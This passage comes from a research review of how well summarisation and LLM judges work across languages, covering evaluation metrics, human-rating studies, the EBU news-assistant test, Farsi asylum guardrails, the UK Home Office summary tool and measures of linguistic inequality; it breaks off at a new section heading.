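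*Re-Evaluating Evaluation for Multilingual Summarization* (Forde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead had raters compare summaries head to head in English, Chinese and Indonesian, which avoids the problem that some people give higher marks than others. The standard metrics were unreliable, and more so in Chinese and Indonesian than in English. Mondshine and colleagues object that neither this study nor Koto and colleagues' reported significance tests, and estimate that such work needs about 400 summaries per language. Their own significance marks may also be unreliable, because some are attached to correlations of 0.01, which are far too small to detect in samples of this size.

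### LLM judges in different languages

An LLM judge can read the article and doesn't need a reference, so it avoids ROUGE's problems with word forms. It should also give the same verdict on the same content in any language. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested five judges for this consistency on parallel texts in 25 languages. The texts included 142 human-written WikiLingua summaries in each of that dataset's languages. The judges assessed these summaries themselves, so a lenient judge would accept them all.

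Fu and Liu measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means that a judge's verdicts in different languages agree no more often than chance would predict, and 1 means that they always agree. The average over all tasks was about 0.3. For yes-or-no verdicts on the summaries, the results were as follows, with the last column worked out from the other two:

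| Judge | Summaries accepted | Kappa | Same verdict in two languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse | 90% | 0.34 | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 0.54 | 79% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 68% | 0.35 | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 | 60% | 0.23 | 63% |
| GPT-3.5 | 56% | 0.17 | 59% |

Kappa understates how consistent some judges are. Aya Expanse gave the same verdict more often than GPT-4o, but its kappa is lower because it accepts nearly everything, so its verdicts would often match by chance. Even so, GPT-4o changed its verdict about one time in five when only the language changed. Grades from 1 to 5 were even less consistent, with kappas from 0.05 to 0.29 on the summaries.

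Verdicts in European languages tended to match the English verdicts better than those in low-resource languages did. Neither a larger model nor multilingual training reliably helped. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) notes that Fu and Liu tested prompt changes only on GPT-4o, and argues that the best way to prompt one judge may not suit another.

Fu and Liu collected no human ratings, and consistent scores can still be inaccurate. Mondshine and colleagues did collect human ratings and compared them with grades from Gemini 1.0 Pro. In low-resource languages the correlation was 0.13 for coherence and 0.12 for completeness. In Yoruba the correlation for coherence was 0.01, so the model's grades did not distinguish coherent summaries from incoherent ones. Gemini 1.0 Pro is an old model, and current models are probably better judges, but someone would have to compare their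 grades with Yoruba speakers' ratings to know.

### When judge and writer learned from the same text

Suppose two models summarise a Yoruba article, one trained mostly on English and the other on Yoruba newspapers. The first writes Yoruba with English sentence patterns. A judge also trained mostly on English may rate those sentences as more natural. It may also miss a wrong word because it has the same gaps in vocabulary as the model that chose it. The grades would then favour the model whose training resembles the judge's, and a developer who relied on them would conclude that English-centric training works well for Yoruba. Adding more judges with similar training wouldn't remove the error.

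Researchers have shown part of this mechanism. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites evidence from English that models favour their own output, and warns that judges often overestimate quality in low-resource languages. Its search of a large archive of language-technology papers found 650 on LLM judges, only 33 of which used them to evaluate output in multilingual or low-resource settings. Most of these relied on a single judge, and many lacked adequate human checks in the languages concerned. The poor agreement between M-Prometheus and other metrics in low-resource languages fits this pattern. A direct test would have native speakers and an LLM judge rate summaries from two models, only one of which shares the judge's training.

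If judges overrate summaries in low-resource languages, their scores hide part of the gap, whereas word-based ROUGE can exaggerate it. Ryu and colleagues' grades for the larger Qwen3.5 differ only slightly between English and Bengali, so the real difference in quality could be larger.

A judge with weak Yoruba can score English translations of the texts instead. Han, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Rethinking Efficient Multilingual Text Summarization Meta-Evaluation* that this two-step method performed best. It may work for checking content, but translation can turn clumsy Yoruba into smooth English and hide errors that a Yoruba reader would notice.

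Human raters avoid the circularity, but studies often use very few. For *BHASA* (2023), a test suite for Southeast Asian languages, three native speakers per language rated summaries of ten articles. A sample that small can expose a metric that fails completely, but it can't measure a modest gap between languages.

### Invented facts

A summary can be fluent and wrong. *SEAHORSE* (2023) separates these qualities with yes-or-no questions about 96,645 summaries in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese. Trained, full-time raters judged the language before they saw the article, then checked whether the article supported everything in the summary. These are the shares of "yes" answers for some of the nine sources of summaries:

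| Source of the summary | Understandable | Grammatical | Fully supported by the article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written reference | 97% | 91% | 54% |
| mT5, 300 million parameters | 86% | 73% | 36% |
| mT5, 13 billion | 96% | 88% | 55% |
| PaLM, prompted with one example | 88% | 79% | 71% |
| PaLM, fine-tuned | 98% | 90% | 69% |

A fluency score is a poor measure of accuracy. The larger mT5 usually wrote grammatically, but 45% of its summaries contained something the article didn't support. Prompted PaLM's sentences were worse written but better supported, probably because it often copied from the article.

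In *Multilingual Summarization with Factual Consistency Evaluation*, Aharoni, Narayan and colleagues (2022) covered many more languages. They fine-tuned the largest mT5 on all of XL-Sum and had three bilingual raters check each summary, covering 100 articles in each of 45 languages. On average, only 44% of the summaries were fully supported by their articles. One French article reported two deaths and 88 suspected cases of cholera in Algeria, but the summary gave "several" deaths and 100 suspected cases.

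The model had learned from reference summaries that often add facts missing from the article, so Aharoni and colleagues used another model to estimate whether each article supported its reference, then trained only on the pairs that passed. The share of fully supported summaries rose to 52%, and the share that raters considered good rose from 37% to 45%. ROUGE-L fell slightly, from 33.7 to 33.0, so choosing between the two models by ROUGE would have meant picking the less accurate one.

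The filter passed 60% of the English training pairs, 49% of the Bengali ones and 37% of the Yoruba ones, but the human ratings don't support the conclusion that training examples are less accurate in languages other than English. Raters found only 30% of the English test references fully supported, about the same as the average for all languages. The filter may detect support better in English, the language of most of its own training examples.

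The ratings varied enormously between languages, partly because the raters and articles differed. Comparing the model with the BBC's own summaries, which the same groups of raters judged, gives a fairer picture:

| Language | Filtered model, fully supported | BBC's summaries, fully supported | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 84% | 61% | +23 |
| English | 52% | 30% | +22 |
| Hausa | 35% | 15% | +20 |
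| Japanese | 19% | 7% | +12 |
| Yoruba | 38% | 33% | +5 |

Aharoni and colleagues single out Hausa and Yoruba summaries as much less accurate than average. By this comparison, Hausa is close to English and only Yoruba is clearly behind. But with 100 articles per language, each difference could be off by ten points or more.

Better automatic checks for invented facts are possible. A model trained on SEAHORSE ratings in only six languages predicted the support ratings across 45 languages with a correlation of 0.52, compared with 0.15 for ROUGE.

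### How much of the gap remains

Aharoni and colleagues' ratings are the broadest test of whether people see the gap that metrics report. The table gives results for the mT5 trained on unfiltered data, with the BBC's own summaries in brackets. Clarity is an average rating, shown on a scale that ends at 1, and the other columns are shares of summaries:

| Languages, by number of training pairs | Clarity | Fully supported | Good summary |
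|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.91 (0.90) | 38% (30%) | 33% (27%) |
| 10,000 to 70,000 | 0.83 (0.87) | 44% (30%) | 37% (27%) |
| 6,000 to 10,000 | 0.84 (0.88) | 42% (31%) | 36% (28%) |
| Under 6,000 | 0.87 (0.89) | 46% (31%) | 39% (27%) |

Raters found the model's English summaries slightly clearer than the BBC's and its summaries in other languages slightly less clear. The gap in clarity between English and the other languages was 0.03 to 0.05, small enough that some of it may be chance. English had no advantage in accuracy or overall quality. Little of the gap remains for a large multilingual model fine-tuned on article-summary pairs in every language.

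This result doesn't extend to languages with little pre-training text. The table groups languages by number of labelled pairs, so its lowest group includes Korean, which has plenty of text online, along with Igbo and Kirundi. The result also doesn't cover small models or models that weren't fine-tuned in the reader's language. When these models write summaries in the wrong language, that is a real failure under any metric.

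For prompted models, human ratings are scarcest where the reported gap is largest. The only human ratings in these studies for a prompted model in an African language other than Arabic are Mondshine and colleagues' Yoruba ratings, which have no English baseline. None of the large rating collections, even the one with 45 languages, includes Khmer, Lao, Georgian, Armenian, Sorani Kurdish or Haitian Creole. In those languages, the evidence that prompted models write poor summaries comes from automatic scores and the researchers' own reading of a few outputs.

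## Observations of summarisation tools in use

Evaluations of finished products, such as chatbots or a government department's own software, show what users receive, but they are weaker evidence about why quality differs between languages. Developers rarely disclose the languages in their training text, and an assistant may search the web before it answers, so a bad answer in Georgian could come from bad search results rather than the model's weak Georgian. Evaluators also seldom have a human-written summary to compare the output with.

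### News questions in 14 languages

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports a test run by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, with the BBC. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real searches, such as "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" Four broadcasters asked them in English, and the rest translated them into their own languages. Finland's Yle tested both Finnish and Swedish, so there were 23 sets of answers in 14 languages.

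Each prompt told the assistant to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible, and broadcasters that normally block AI assistants from their sites lifted the blocks for the test. A good answer therefore depended on finding relevant articles and condensing them. This task overlaps with summarising, but the journalists rated answers to questions rather than summaries of a given text. An assistant could fail by choosing the wrong article, which can't happen when the user supplies the article.

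The 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Gemini did worst, at 76%, mainly because of missing or misleading sources. The other three ranged from 30% to 37%. Some of the errors were ones that a summariser could also make:

- **Lithuanian.** ChatGPT attributed views on a minerals deal to Ukraine's president, although the article made clear that they were the economy minister's.
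- **Czech.** Copilot took a politician's praise of NATO from an interview and presented it as fact.
- **Italian.** Copilot described the effort to raise a sunken yacht without mentioning that a diver had died during the work, which had caused a long delay.

Similar errors occurred in English. Gemini credited Canada's CBC with an explanation of the Los Angeles fires, but none of the pages it linked to were from CBC.

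The rates varied widely between the 23 sets:

| Significant problem | All answers | Lowest set | Highest set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 45% | 26% | 67% |
| Sources | 31% | 14% | 51% |
| Accuracy | 20% | 8% | 40% |
| Missing context | 14% | 4% | 24% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 6% | 1% | 17% |

Each set has only about 120 answers, so chance could easily move its overall rate by nine points in either direction. But chance alone can't explain a range from 26% to 67%, and neither can the questions, because every broadcaster used the same ones.

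Language is one of several possible causes of the variation. A different group of journalists rated each set, and some groups may have been stricter than others despite shared instructions and examples. The broadcasters also differ in how much they publish online and how easily an assistant can read their sites. EBU researchers list these possibilities alongside the assistants' weaker command of some languages, and warn that they did not design the study to compare languages. Three broadcasters tested German and three tested French, so comparing broadcasters that share a language could show how much of the variation has other causes, but the table of ranges doesn't identify the broadcasters with the highest and lowest rates.

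On its web page for the study, the EBU states that AI misrepresents news "no matter which language, territory, or AI platform is tested". The results support this in the sense that problems turned up in every language, but they don't show that problems were equally common in each.

The study did find one difference between English and the other languages. Assistants were significantly less likely to omit source links altogether when they answered in English. The published comparison is between 597 English answers and all 3,062 answers, including the English ones, so it understates the gap. Georgia's public broadcaster also reported that most answers relied on English-language summaries that were easy to find online, even though the prompt specified the broadcaster's own site.

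The EBU researchers suggest that English-dominated training data may make English pages more likely to appear in the answers. But an assistant's search engine has its own index and ranking method, so English pages could rank higher simply because there are more of them, whatever the language model learned in pre-training.

Radio-Canada got an answer in French from ChatGPT that Donald Trump's trade war was aimed mainly at Canada and Mexico. The Belgian broadcaster VRT got an answer in Dutch from Perplexity that it was aimed mainly at the European Union. The assistants were different and were instructed to use different broadcasters' reporting, so the comparison can't show that the language of the question changed the answer.

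Each of the 14 languages has a public broadcaster in Europe or the Caucasus, and most have plenty of digital text. The study includes no African or South Asian languages, so it provides no evidence about Yoruba or Bengali. Of the 14, only Georgian was also among the low-resource languages in Palen-Michel and Lignos's tests of prompted models.

The figures also describe products from mid-2025, when ChatGPT's free version ran on GPT-4o. In the BBC's tests, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in an earlier round to 37% in this one. Only the BBC had results from both rounds, so the study can show improvement only in English. In July 2026 the EBU was still citing the October 2025 figures, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). By then, 10% of respondents to the Reuters Institute's annual survey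 used AI chatbots for news, up from 7% a year earlier.

### English and Farsi answers for asylum seekers

A much smaller experiment made language the main factor. Roya Pakzad, a former Mozilla Foundation fellow, and Daniel Nissani, of the software company Mozilla.ai, wrote 30 scenarios in English and had a person check the Farsi translations. In *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, they describe the scenarios as questions that asylum seekers might ask a chatbot or that officials might use to prepare an interview. One is about whether an Iranian's parents can send money abroad in cryptocurrency and which sanctions exemptions cover education. Answering it well requires knowledge of financial rules as well as fluent Farsi.

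Two researchers put all 60 prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Mistral Small. One of them, who is fluent in Farsi, then rated the answers against a written policy. It required, for example, that answers reflect the real dangers asylum seekers face and refer them to professionals on medical or legal matters.

Three guardrails, programs that check a model's output against such a policy, scored the same answers. FlowJudge gives 1 to 5 points, Glider gives 0 to 4, and the third, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, gives a pass or a fail. These are the average scores from the human rater and from the first two guardrails, which used the English version of the policy:

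| Model and language of the answers | Human, 1 to 5 | FlowJudge, 1 to 5 | Glider, 0 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, English | 4.53 | 4.83 | 2.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Farsi | 4.31 | 4.72 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o, English | 3.93 | 4.16 | 2.20 |
| GPT-4o, Farsi | 3.66 | 4.56 | 1.30 |
| Mistral Small, English | 4.10 | 4.20 | 2.46 |
| Mistral Small, Farsi | 3.55 | 4.65 | 2.06 |

The human rater gave all three models lower scores in Farsi. FlowJudge gave GPT-4o and Mistral Small higher scores in Farsi, so a developer who relied on it would have concluded that these models served Farsi speakers better. Glider's scores were also lower in Farsi, but the size of the gap differed from the human rater's.

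The human ratings are uncertain. Pakzad and Nissani report them a second time on Glider's scale of 0 to 4, but subtracting a point from each average in the table doesn't produce the second set. The mismatch is as large as 0.27 points, which equals GPT-4o's gap between English and Farsi. English scores higher for all three models in both sets, but only Mistral Small's gap is large in both (0.55 and 0.94 points). With 30 scenarios and one rater, who may have had expectations about the result, the smaller gaps could easily be noise.

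Pakzad and Nissani also checked whether the language of the policy affected the guardrails' verdicts. They gave each guardrail the same answers twice, once with the English policy and once with a Farsi translation. Glider's score changed by two points or more for 22 to 32 of the 60 answers, depending on the model. FlowJudge's score changed that much for at most two answers, but it gave high scores to nearly everything, which left little room for change. GPT-5-nano switched between pass and fail for 6 to 13 answers, on average over three runs. The human rater passed all 30 of Mistral Small's English answers, but GPT-5-nano failed 11 of them under the English policy and 3 under the Farsi one.

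Some of these changes may have nothing to do with language, because a language model can give different verdicts when run twice on the same text. Pakzad and Nissani ran Glider only once, and they don't report how often GPT-5-nano's verdicts changed when the policy stayed in one language. Without that baseline, the figures don't isolate the effect of Farsi.

The guardrails' explanations contained more obvious errors. Glider criticised an answer for using names that did not appear in it, and in another case a guardrail assumed that the user was Syrian although the prompt gave no nationality. The guardrails invented such details more often when the policy or the answer was in Farsi. When asked how long a rejected asylum seeker in Milan has to appeal, the models gave periods of around 15 or 30 days, and the Farsi and English answers did not always match. FlowJudge described answers to this question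 as factual, although it could not look up Italian law.

Fu and Liu had found that LLM judges often change their verdict when only the language changes, and these results suggest that the same weakness affects the programs that check chatbots in use. The results are weaker evidence about summaries, because none of the prompts included a document to summarise.

*From Evaluation to Guardrails* (2026) describes the wider evaluation that the scenarios grew out of. Native speakers from the organisation Respond Crisis Translation scored answers to 120 pairs of refugee and asylum scenarios across English, Farsi, Arabic, Sorani Kurdish and Pashto. Unsafe referrals were among the recurring failures. For example, advising a political refugee to contact their own country's embassy could expose them to arrest. The post doesn't give scores for each language, but the evaluation did include native speakers'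 judgements of answers in Sorani Kurdish, a language missing from the large collections of human ratings of summaries.

### Summaries of interpreted asylum interviews

The UK's Home Office uses a language model to summarise asylum interviews, whose transcripts can exceed 50 pages. In *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing that calls for the tool's suspension, Alsherif and Deen (2026) identify the model as GPT-4o. Many applicants speak through an interpreter, and the Home Office provides interpreters for 191 languages and dialects. The minister Alex Norris said in a written answer to Parliament, *Asylum* (2025), that the department did not use AI for interpreting or translation.

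The transcripts are therefore presumably in English, like the summaries. If so, the model doesn't have to read or write Pashto, and the weaknesses that appear when models write in low-resource languages don't directly apply. The campaign organisation Open Rights Group argues in *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) that a model trained mostly on English and Western sources adds a risk of misinterpretation when it summarises interviews with people whose first language is not English. The argument is plausible, but it concerns how the model handles an interpreter's English and unfamiliar circumstances, and the paper tests neither.

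*Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (Open Rights Group, 2026) describes how such errors might arise. It cites research showing that language models handle ambiguity and implied meaning poorly and are less accurate about cultures that English texts rarely describe. An interpreted answer could easily present all of these difficulties. For instance, an applicant may use a local term for a militia, which the interpreter translates as a vague English word and the model then omits as unimportant.

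The Home Office piloted the tool in 2024 and published the results as *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). Decision-makers logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it. Reviewing transcripts took 23 minutes less on average with the tool, a saving of 32%. Technical specialists had checked every summary beforehand and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete.

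The Home Office evaluation doesn't mention interpreters or report any results by language. It compared case outcomes with and without the tool for the most common nationality and found no significant difference, but the pilot was too small to test the other characteristics fully. Nationality is also only a rough guide to language, since people from one country may speak several. If the 9% removal rate applies to about as many summaries as there were logged cases, the specialists removed only about 30, too few to compare error rates across many languages.

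Critics often cite another figure from the pilot, that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries. The survey had 26 responses, so this is probably six people. The survey also measured confidence rather than accuracy, and a caseworker who reads only the English transcript can't tell whether the interpreter's version was accurate.

Reviewers found about the same proportion of decisions acceptable in both groups, and the Home Office concluded that the tool had no effect on decision quality. But according to the legal opinion, nobody measured whether the summaries picked out the relevant facts. To test whether language affects the summaries, evaluators would have to measure this for interviews in several languages and compare the results with those for interviews held in English. They would also need bilingual readers to compare the transcript with the applicant's own words, to separate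 the interpreter's errors from the model's.

When answering a question about accuracy on 20 April 2026, Norris repeated the pilot's error rate without breaking it down by language. The tool went into operation a week later. Norris told Parliament that decision-makers must still read all the evidence, and that arrangements for monitoring the tool were being set out. Alsherif and Deen object that caseworkers don't have to check the summary against the transcript, and that applicants can't see or correct it. The Home Office said in April 2025 that it had completed an equality impact assessment of the tool, but according to Alsherif and Deen's briefing it had not published the assessment by June 2026, so outsiders can't check whether it considered language.

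## Fairness: what the gap costs speakers of under-represented languages

The gap can harm a speaker of Yoruba or Khmer in four ways: they may get a worse summary or none, pay more to process the same text, rely on a summary with errors they can't check for, or have to switch to English. The evidence for each harm is part measurement and part inference.

| Harm | Measured | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
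| Worse or missing summaries | Lower automatic scores, and output in the wrong language | How much less useful the summaries are to readers of most low-resource languages |
| Higher price | Tokens needed for the same content | How many people use the tools less because of the cost |
| Errors the reader can't check | Share of summaries with statements that the article doesn't support | How often those statements mislead someone |
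| Pressure to use English | More English in chatbot conversations than local knowledge of English would suggest | That people switch because models are weak in their own language |

The extra cost is trivial for a reader processing one article but noticeable for a newspaper or ministry processing a million. At GPT-4o's input price of $2.50 per million tokens, a million articles of 1,000 English tokens each would cost $2,500 to process in English and, with the premium that Roy and colleagues measured, about $5,900 in Yoruba.

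Unchecked errors are mainly a problem when the summary is in a different language from the article. A Yoruba speaker can check a Yoruba summary against a Yoruba article, just as an English speaker can in English. If the article is in English and the reader doesn't know English, they can't make that comparison. Pakzad and Nissani's tests of guardrails in Farsi showed that automatic checks are a poor substitute for it.

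### Classes of languages and counts of models

In *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*, Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020) sorted 2,485 languages into six classes by the amount of available training data. They counted labelled datasets in two large catalogues and used Wikipedia pages to measure unlabelled text.

| Class | Name | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
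| 0 | The Left-Behinds | Dahalo, Warlpiri | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | The Scraping-Bys | Cherokee, Bhojpuri | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | The Hopefuls | Zulu, Lao | 19 | 0.3 billion |
| 3 | The Rising Stars | Bengali, Indonesian | 28 | 1.1 billion |
| 4 | The Underdogs | Russian, Korean | 18 | 1.6 billion |
| 5 | The Winners | English, Spanish | 7 | 2.5 billion |

The classes distinguish a shortage of unlabelled text from a shortage of labelled datasets, which the term "low-resource" combines. Class 3 languages have a fair amount of unlabelled text but few labelled datasets, so pre-training helps them a great deal. Class 0 languages have almost no unlabelled text, and Joshi and colleagues expect pre-training to leave them even further behind.

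Population doesn't determine a language's class. Joshi and colleagues compare two national languages with 29 million and 18 million native speakers. The larger language has about 2 million Wikipedia articles and 69 labelled datasets, while the smaller has 5,500 articles and two datasets. The method is crude because it counts each dataset as one unit, whatever its size, and the counts predate most of today's models.

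In *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (2026), Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues counted the models available for 6,003 languages on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing AI models. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, was 0.910, where 1 would mean that one language had all the models. It rose to 0.966 when they counted only single-language models. Many multilingual models list hundreds of languages but work badly in some of them, so the lower figure may understate the inequality.

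Among languages with at least one model, a language with ten times as many speakers had only about twice as many models. Breton, with around 200,000 speakers, had as many models as Igbo, with about 31 million. Nigerian Pidgin had 10 models for some 85 million speakers, and Chittagonian, a language of Bangladesh, had one for 13 million. Latin and Old English had more models than expected for their numbers of living speakers.

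Occhini and colleagues acknowledge that these counts measure effort, and one good Igbo model would be more useful than a hundred bad ones. A Gini of 0 isn't a sensible goal either, since it would require as many models for a language of 200 people as for Hindi. The comparison between Breton and Igbo is stronger evidence of unfairness because it accounts for how many people speak each language.

### Averages by speaker and by language

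Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, proposed a measure that combines how well a technology works in each language with how much demand there is for it. Utility, u, is performance as a share of the best possible:

u = performance in the language / best possible performance

Where no maximum exists, the best-performing language takes its place. Demand, d, depends on the number of speakers, n, and on an exponent, τ (tau), which sets how much that number matters:

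d = n^τ / (sum of n^τ over all languages)

The overall score, M, is the sum of d × u over all languages. Every speaker has equal weight when τ = 1, and every language has equal weight when τ = 0. Values in between are compromises between the two.

Suppose three languages have 400, 50 and 5 million speakers, and a summariser has utilities of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.3 in them:

| Language | Speakers | Utility | Weight, τ = 1 | Weight, τ = 0.5 | Weight, τ = 0 |
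|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 million | 1.0 | 0.879 | 0.682 | 0.333 |
| B | 50 million | 0.6 | 0.110 | 0.241 | 0.333 |
| C | 5 million | 0.3 | 0.011 | 0.076 | 0.333 |
| Overall score | | | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.63 |

The same summariser looks nearly perfect when its score is averaged over speakers, but mediocre when it is averaged over languages. If the developer dropped language C, the average over speakers would fall from 0.948 to 0.945, a barely noticeable change, while the average over languages would fall from 0.63 to 0.53.

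The choice of τ also changes which language a developer should improve next. Improving B by 0.3 adds 0.033 to the score by speaker, ten times as much as the same improvement in C, but the two improvements add equal amounts to the score by language. When Blasi and colleagues applied the measure to real technologies, counting by speaker ranked Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish as the top priorities for improvement. Intermediate values of τ gave priority to languages such as Amharic, Bengali and Yoruba, and counting mostly by language gave priority to languages with very few speakers, such as Warlpiri and North Sami.

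Giving every speaker equal weight is a better starting point for judging a summariser than giving every language equal weight, because bad summaries harm people and there is no good reason for a speaker of A to count for less than a speaker of C. Weighting languages equally gives each speaker of C 80 times the weight of a speaker of A. That makes sense if the aim is to keep languages in use, since the loss is one language whether it had five million speakers or five thousand, but it makes less sense for measuring how well people can read the news.

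But in any average, good service to one group can offset bad service to another. A fairer report would give the utility for each language and the share of people whose language falls below some usable level. If that level were 0.7 in the invented case, 55 million of 455 million people, or 12%, would fall below it, despite the score of 0.95.

The number of speakers is also an imperfect measure of demand. Many speakers of C may read A comfortably and need no summaries in C, while others read only C. Blasi and colleagues also warn that usefulness may not rise in proportion to measured performance, so a summary with a measured utility of 0.3 could be useless.

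The measure was applied to six tasks, including translation and question answering, but not to summarisation. Existing summarisation scores can't be used to calculate it because they aren't comparable across languages. For example, dividing the jointly fine-tuned mT5's ROUGE-2 scores by its highest score, which is for Japanese, would give English a utility of only 0.65 and Bengali 0.49. Computing the measure properly for summarisation would require people to rate summaries in many languages on a common scale.

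### Language, income and the use of AI

Microsoft estimates how many working-age people use generative AI in each country from data that its own products collect, adjusted for differences in devices, internet access and population. The 2025 figures come from Microsoft (2026) and those for the first quarter of 2026 from Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026*. A Chinese-language news report, IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), gives the second quarter:

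| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in points | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap has widened in percentage points, as Microsoft says, but use has grown at nearly the same relative pace in both groups. The table can't show how much of the gap comes from language, because richer countries also have better electricity, internet access and schools.

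Misra, Zamir and colleagues (2025), in *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, tried to separate these causes. They classified 147 economies by whether the dominant language is low-resource, then compared AI use. In 2025, 9.9% of working-age people used AI in countries where a low-resource language dominates, against 21.3% elsewhere. After they adjusted for income per person, electricity, internet access and age, a gap of 2.1 percentage points remained. They estimated that AI use in the low-resource-language countries would be about 21% higher without the language disadvantage.

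The adjustment removed roughly four fifths of the 11.4-point gap. Most of the gap is therefore associated with income, infrastructure and age, and language could explain at most a modest part of the rest. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* also names Malawi and Laos as countries where use is lower even after adjusting for income and internet access.

The 21% estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 4% to 38%. Misra and colleagues estimated the gap in four ways, and two of the four confidence intervals include zero. After weighting, the effective sample size was only about 21 countries. They also didn't adjust for literacy or schooling, and low levels of either could reduce AI use whatever the language. Their claim that language "independently" drives the gap is stronger than this evidence supports.

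The country labels probably have the opposite effect, making the language gap look smaller. Chad and the Democratic Republic of the Congo are in the high-resource comparison group because French is an official language there, although many of their people don't speak it. Misra and colleagues report that other ways of labelling countries gave similar or larger gaps. Bangladesh is in their middle group, so the estimate doesn't cover Bengali.

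A language can also gain support while a country's income barely changes. Microsoft credits better performance in Asian languages for part of the growth in AI use in early 2026, which was fastest in South Korea, Thailand and Japan. Japan is rich and well connected, yet only 24.7% of its working-age people used AI in the second quarter, below the average for the Global North. Poor AI output in Japanese might have held people back, but so might an older population or different work habits.

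### Evidence that people switch to English

The best data on which languages people use come from *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026). They analysed 686,722 conversations that 54,841 people had with Microsoft's free Copilot chatbot between April and September 2024. They included up to 250 users per country, each with at least five conversations.

In Europe and the Americas, the share of users who wrote mostly in English was generally smaller than the share of the population that knows English, while in Asia and Africa it was larger. African languages were almost absent. Daepp and Slaughter also compared use with scores on MMLU-ProX, a test of knowledge in many languages. Languages that scored below about 65, even Arabic, appeared less than a hundredth as often as English. Above that level, use rose with the score.

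This pattern could arise because people gave up on their own language when the chatbot handled it badly, but it could also partly reflect who the users were and what they used the chatbot for. Early users in Nigeria or India are probably better educated than their neighbours and know more English, so comparing them with the whole population exaggerates the switch to English. Schooling was also the main use in two thirds of countries, especially poorer ones. Where schools teach in English, students will paste in English assignments no matter how well the chatbot writes Hausa.

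Daepp and Slaughter state that their study can't show causes. They suggest checking whether people start using a language more after a new model improves sharply in it, since income and internet access would stay nearly constant. The data are also from 2024, and models have become much better in many languages since then.

People face pressure to switch languages elsewhere online as well as in chatbots. Trang Nguyen, who directs the Coalition on Digital Impact, reports in CircleID's *AI Is Raising the Stakes for Language Inclusion on the Internet* on a survey of organisations that work with underserved language communities. Only about 29% said that those communities could navigate the internet in their native language. The survey asked organisations rather than speakers, but the results suggest that a better summariser would remove one barrier among many. Joshi and colleagues warned in 2020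 that poor technology could draw people away from small languages altogether, though no usage data yet show this happening.

### A review of 207 safety studies

In *Position*, Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026) argue that speakers of low-resource languages face a "dual curse", in which models produce more harmful content in these languages and follow ordinary instructions less well. The paper is about safety, not summaries, but a summariser that ignores instructions or refuses to summarise a harmless article also fails its users.

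Lucas and colleagues reviewed 207 studies of safety in language models. They classed 189 (91.3%) as wholly or mostly about English and found that only 18 (8.7%) meaningfully evaluated low-resource languages. These figures measure how much researchers have studied those languages, not how well models perform in them. Because the review covered only papers written in English, Lucas and colleagues infer that 8.7% is probably too high. It seems more likely to be too low, since an English-only search would miss papers written in Portuguese or Indonesian that test models in those languages.

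The paper's most striking numbers come from an older study of GPT-4. The rate of harmful output was 1% in English and 35% in low-resource languages, where the model also followed instructions less often, by about 20 percentage points. Lucas and colleagues credit these figures to Shen and colleagues' *The Language Barrier* (2024) and acknowledge that the figures need independent replication. In their opening example, they attribute failures in Javanese to GPT-5 but cite the same study, which appeared before GPT-5 existed. Later, they attribute the same behaviour to GPT-4.

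The two papers also differ on when the problems begin. Lucas and colleagues, who cite *The Language Barrier*, write that both problems appear during alignment, the later training that teaches a model to be helpful and avoid harm. *The Language Barrier* reports this only for harmful output. It found that the gap in following instructions already existed after pre-training and that alignment widened it. That gap is more relevant to summarisation, and this finding fits the view that too little pre-training text is the cause better than Lucas and colleagues' account does.

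Alignment made Llama 2 safer in both high-resource and low-resource languages, but much more so in high-resource ones. According to figures that Lucas and colleagues reproduce, harmful output fell from 77.4% to 35.6% in high-resource languages and from 80.4% to 57.0% in low-resource ones.

Lucas and colleagues ran their own test of 20 programs that detect harmful content. Average accuracy was 82.8% in standard American English and 67.1% across 50 other English dialects, so even speakers of a high-resource language can be under-represented. Fine-tuning on dialect examples cut the average gap to 0.2 percentage points or less, but for six dialects the programs still missed harmful content 5.6 to 6.4 points more often. These results only partly support the researchers' argument that later training can't fully repair what pre-training left out.

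### Whether translation is good enough

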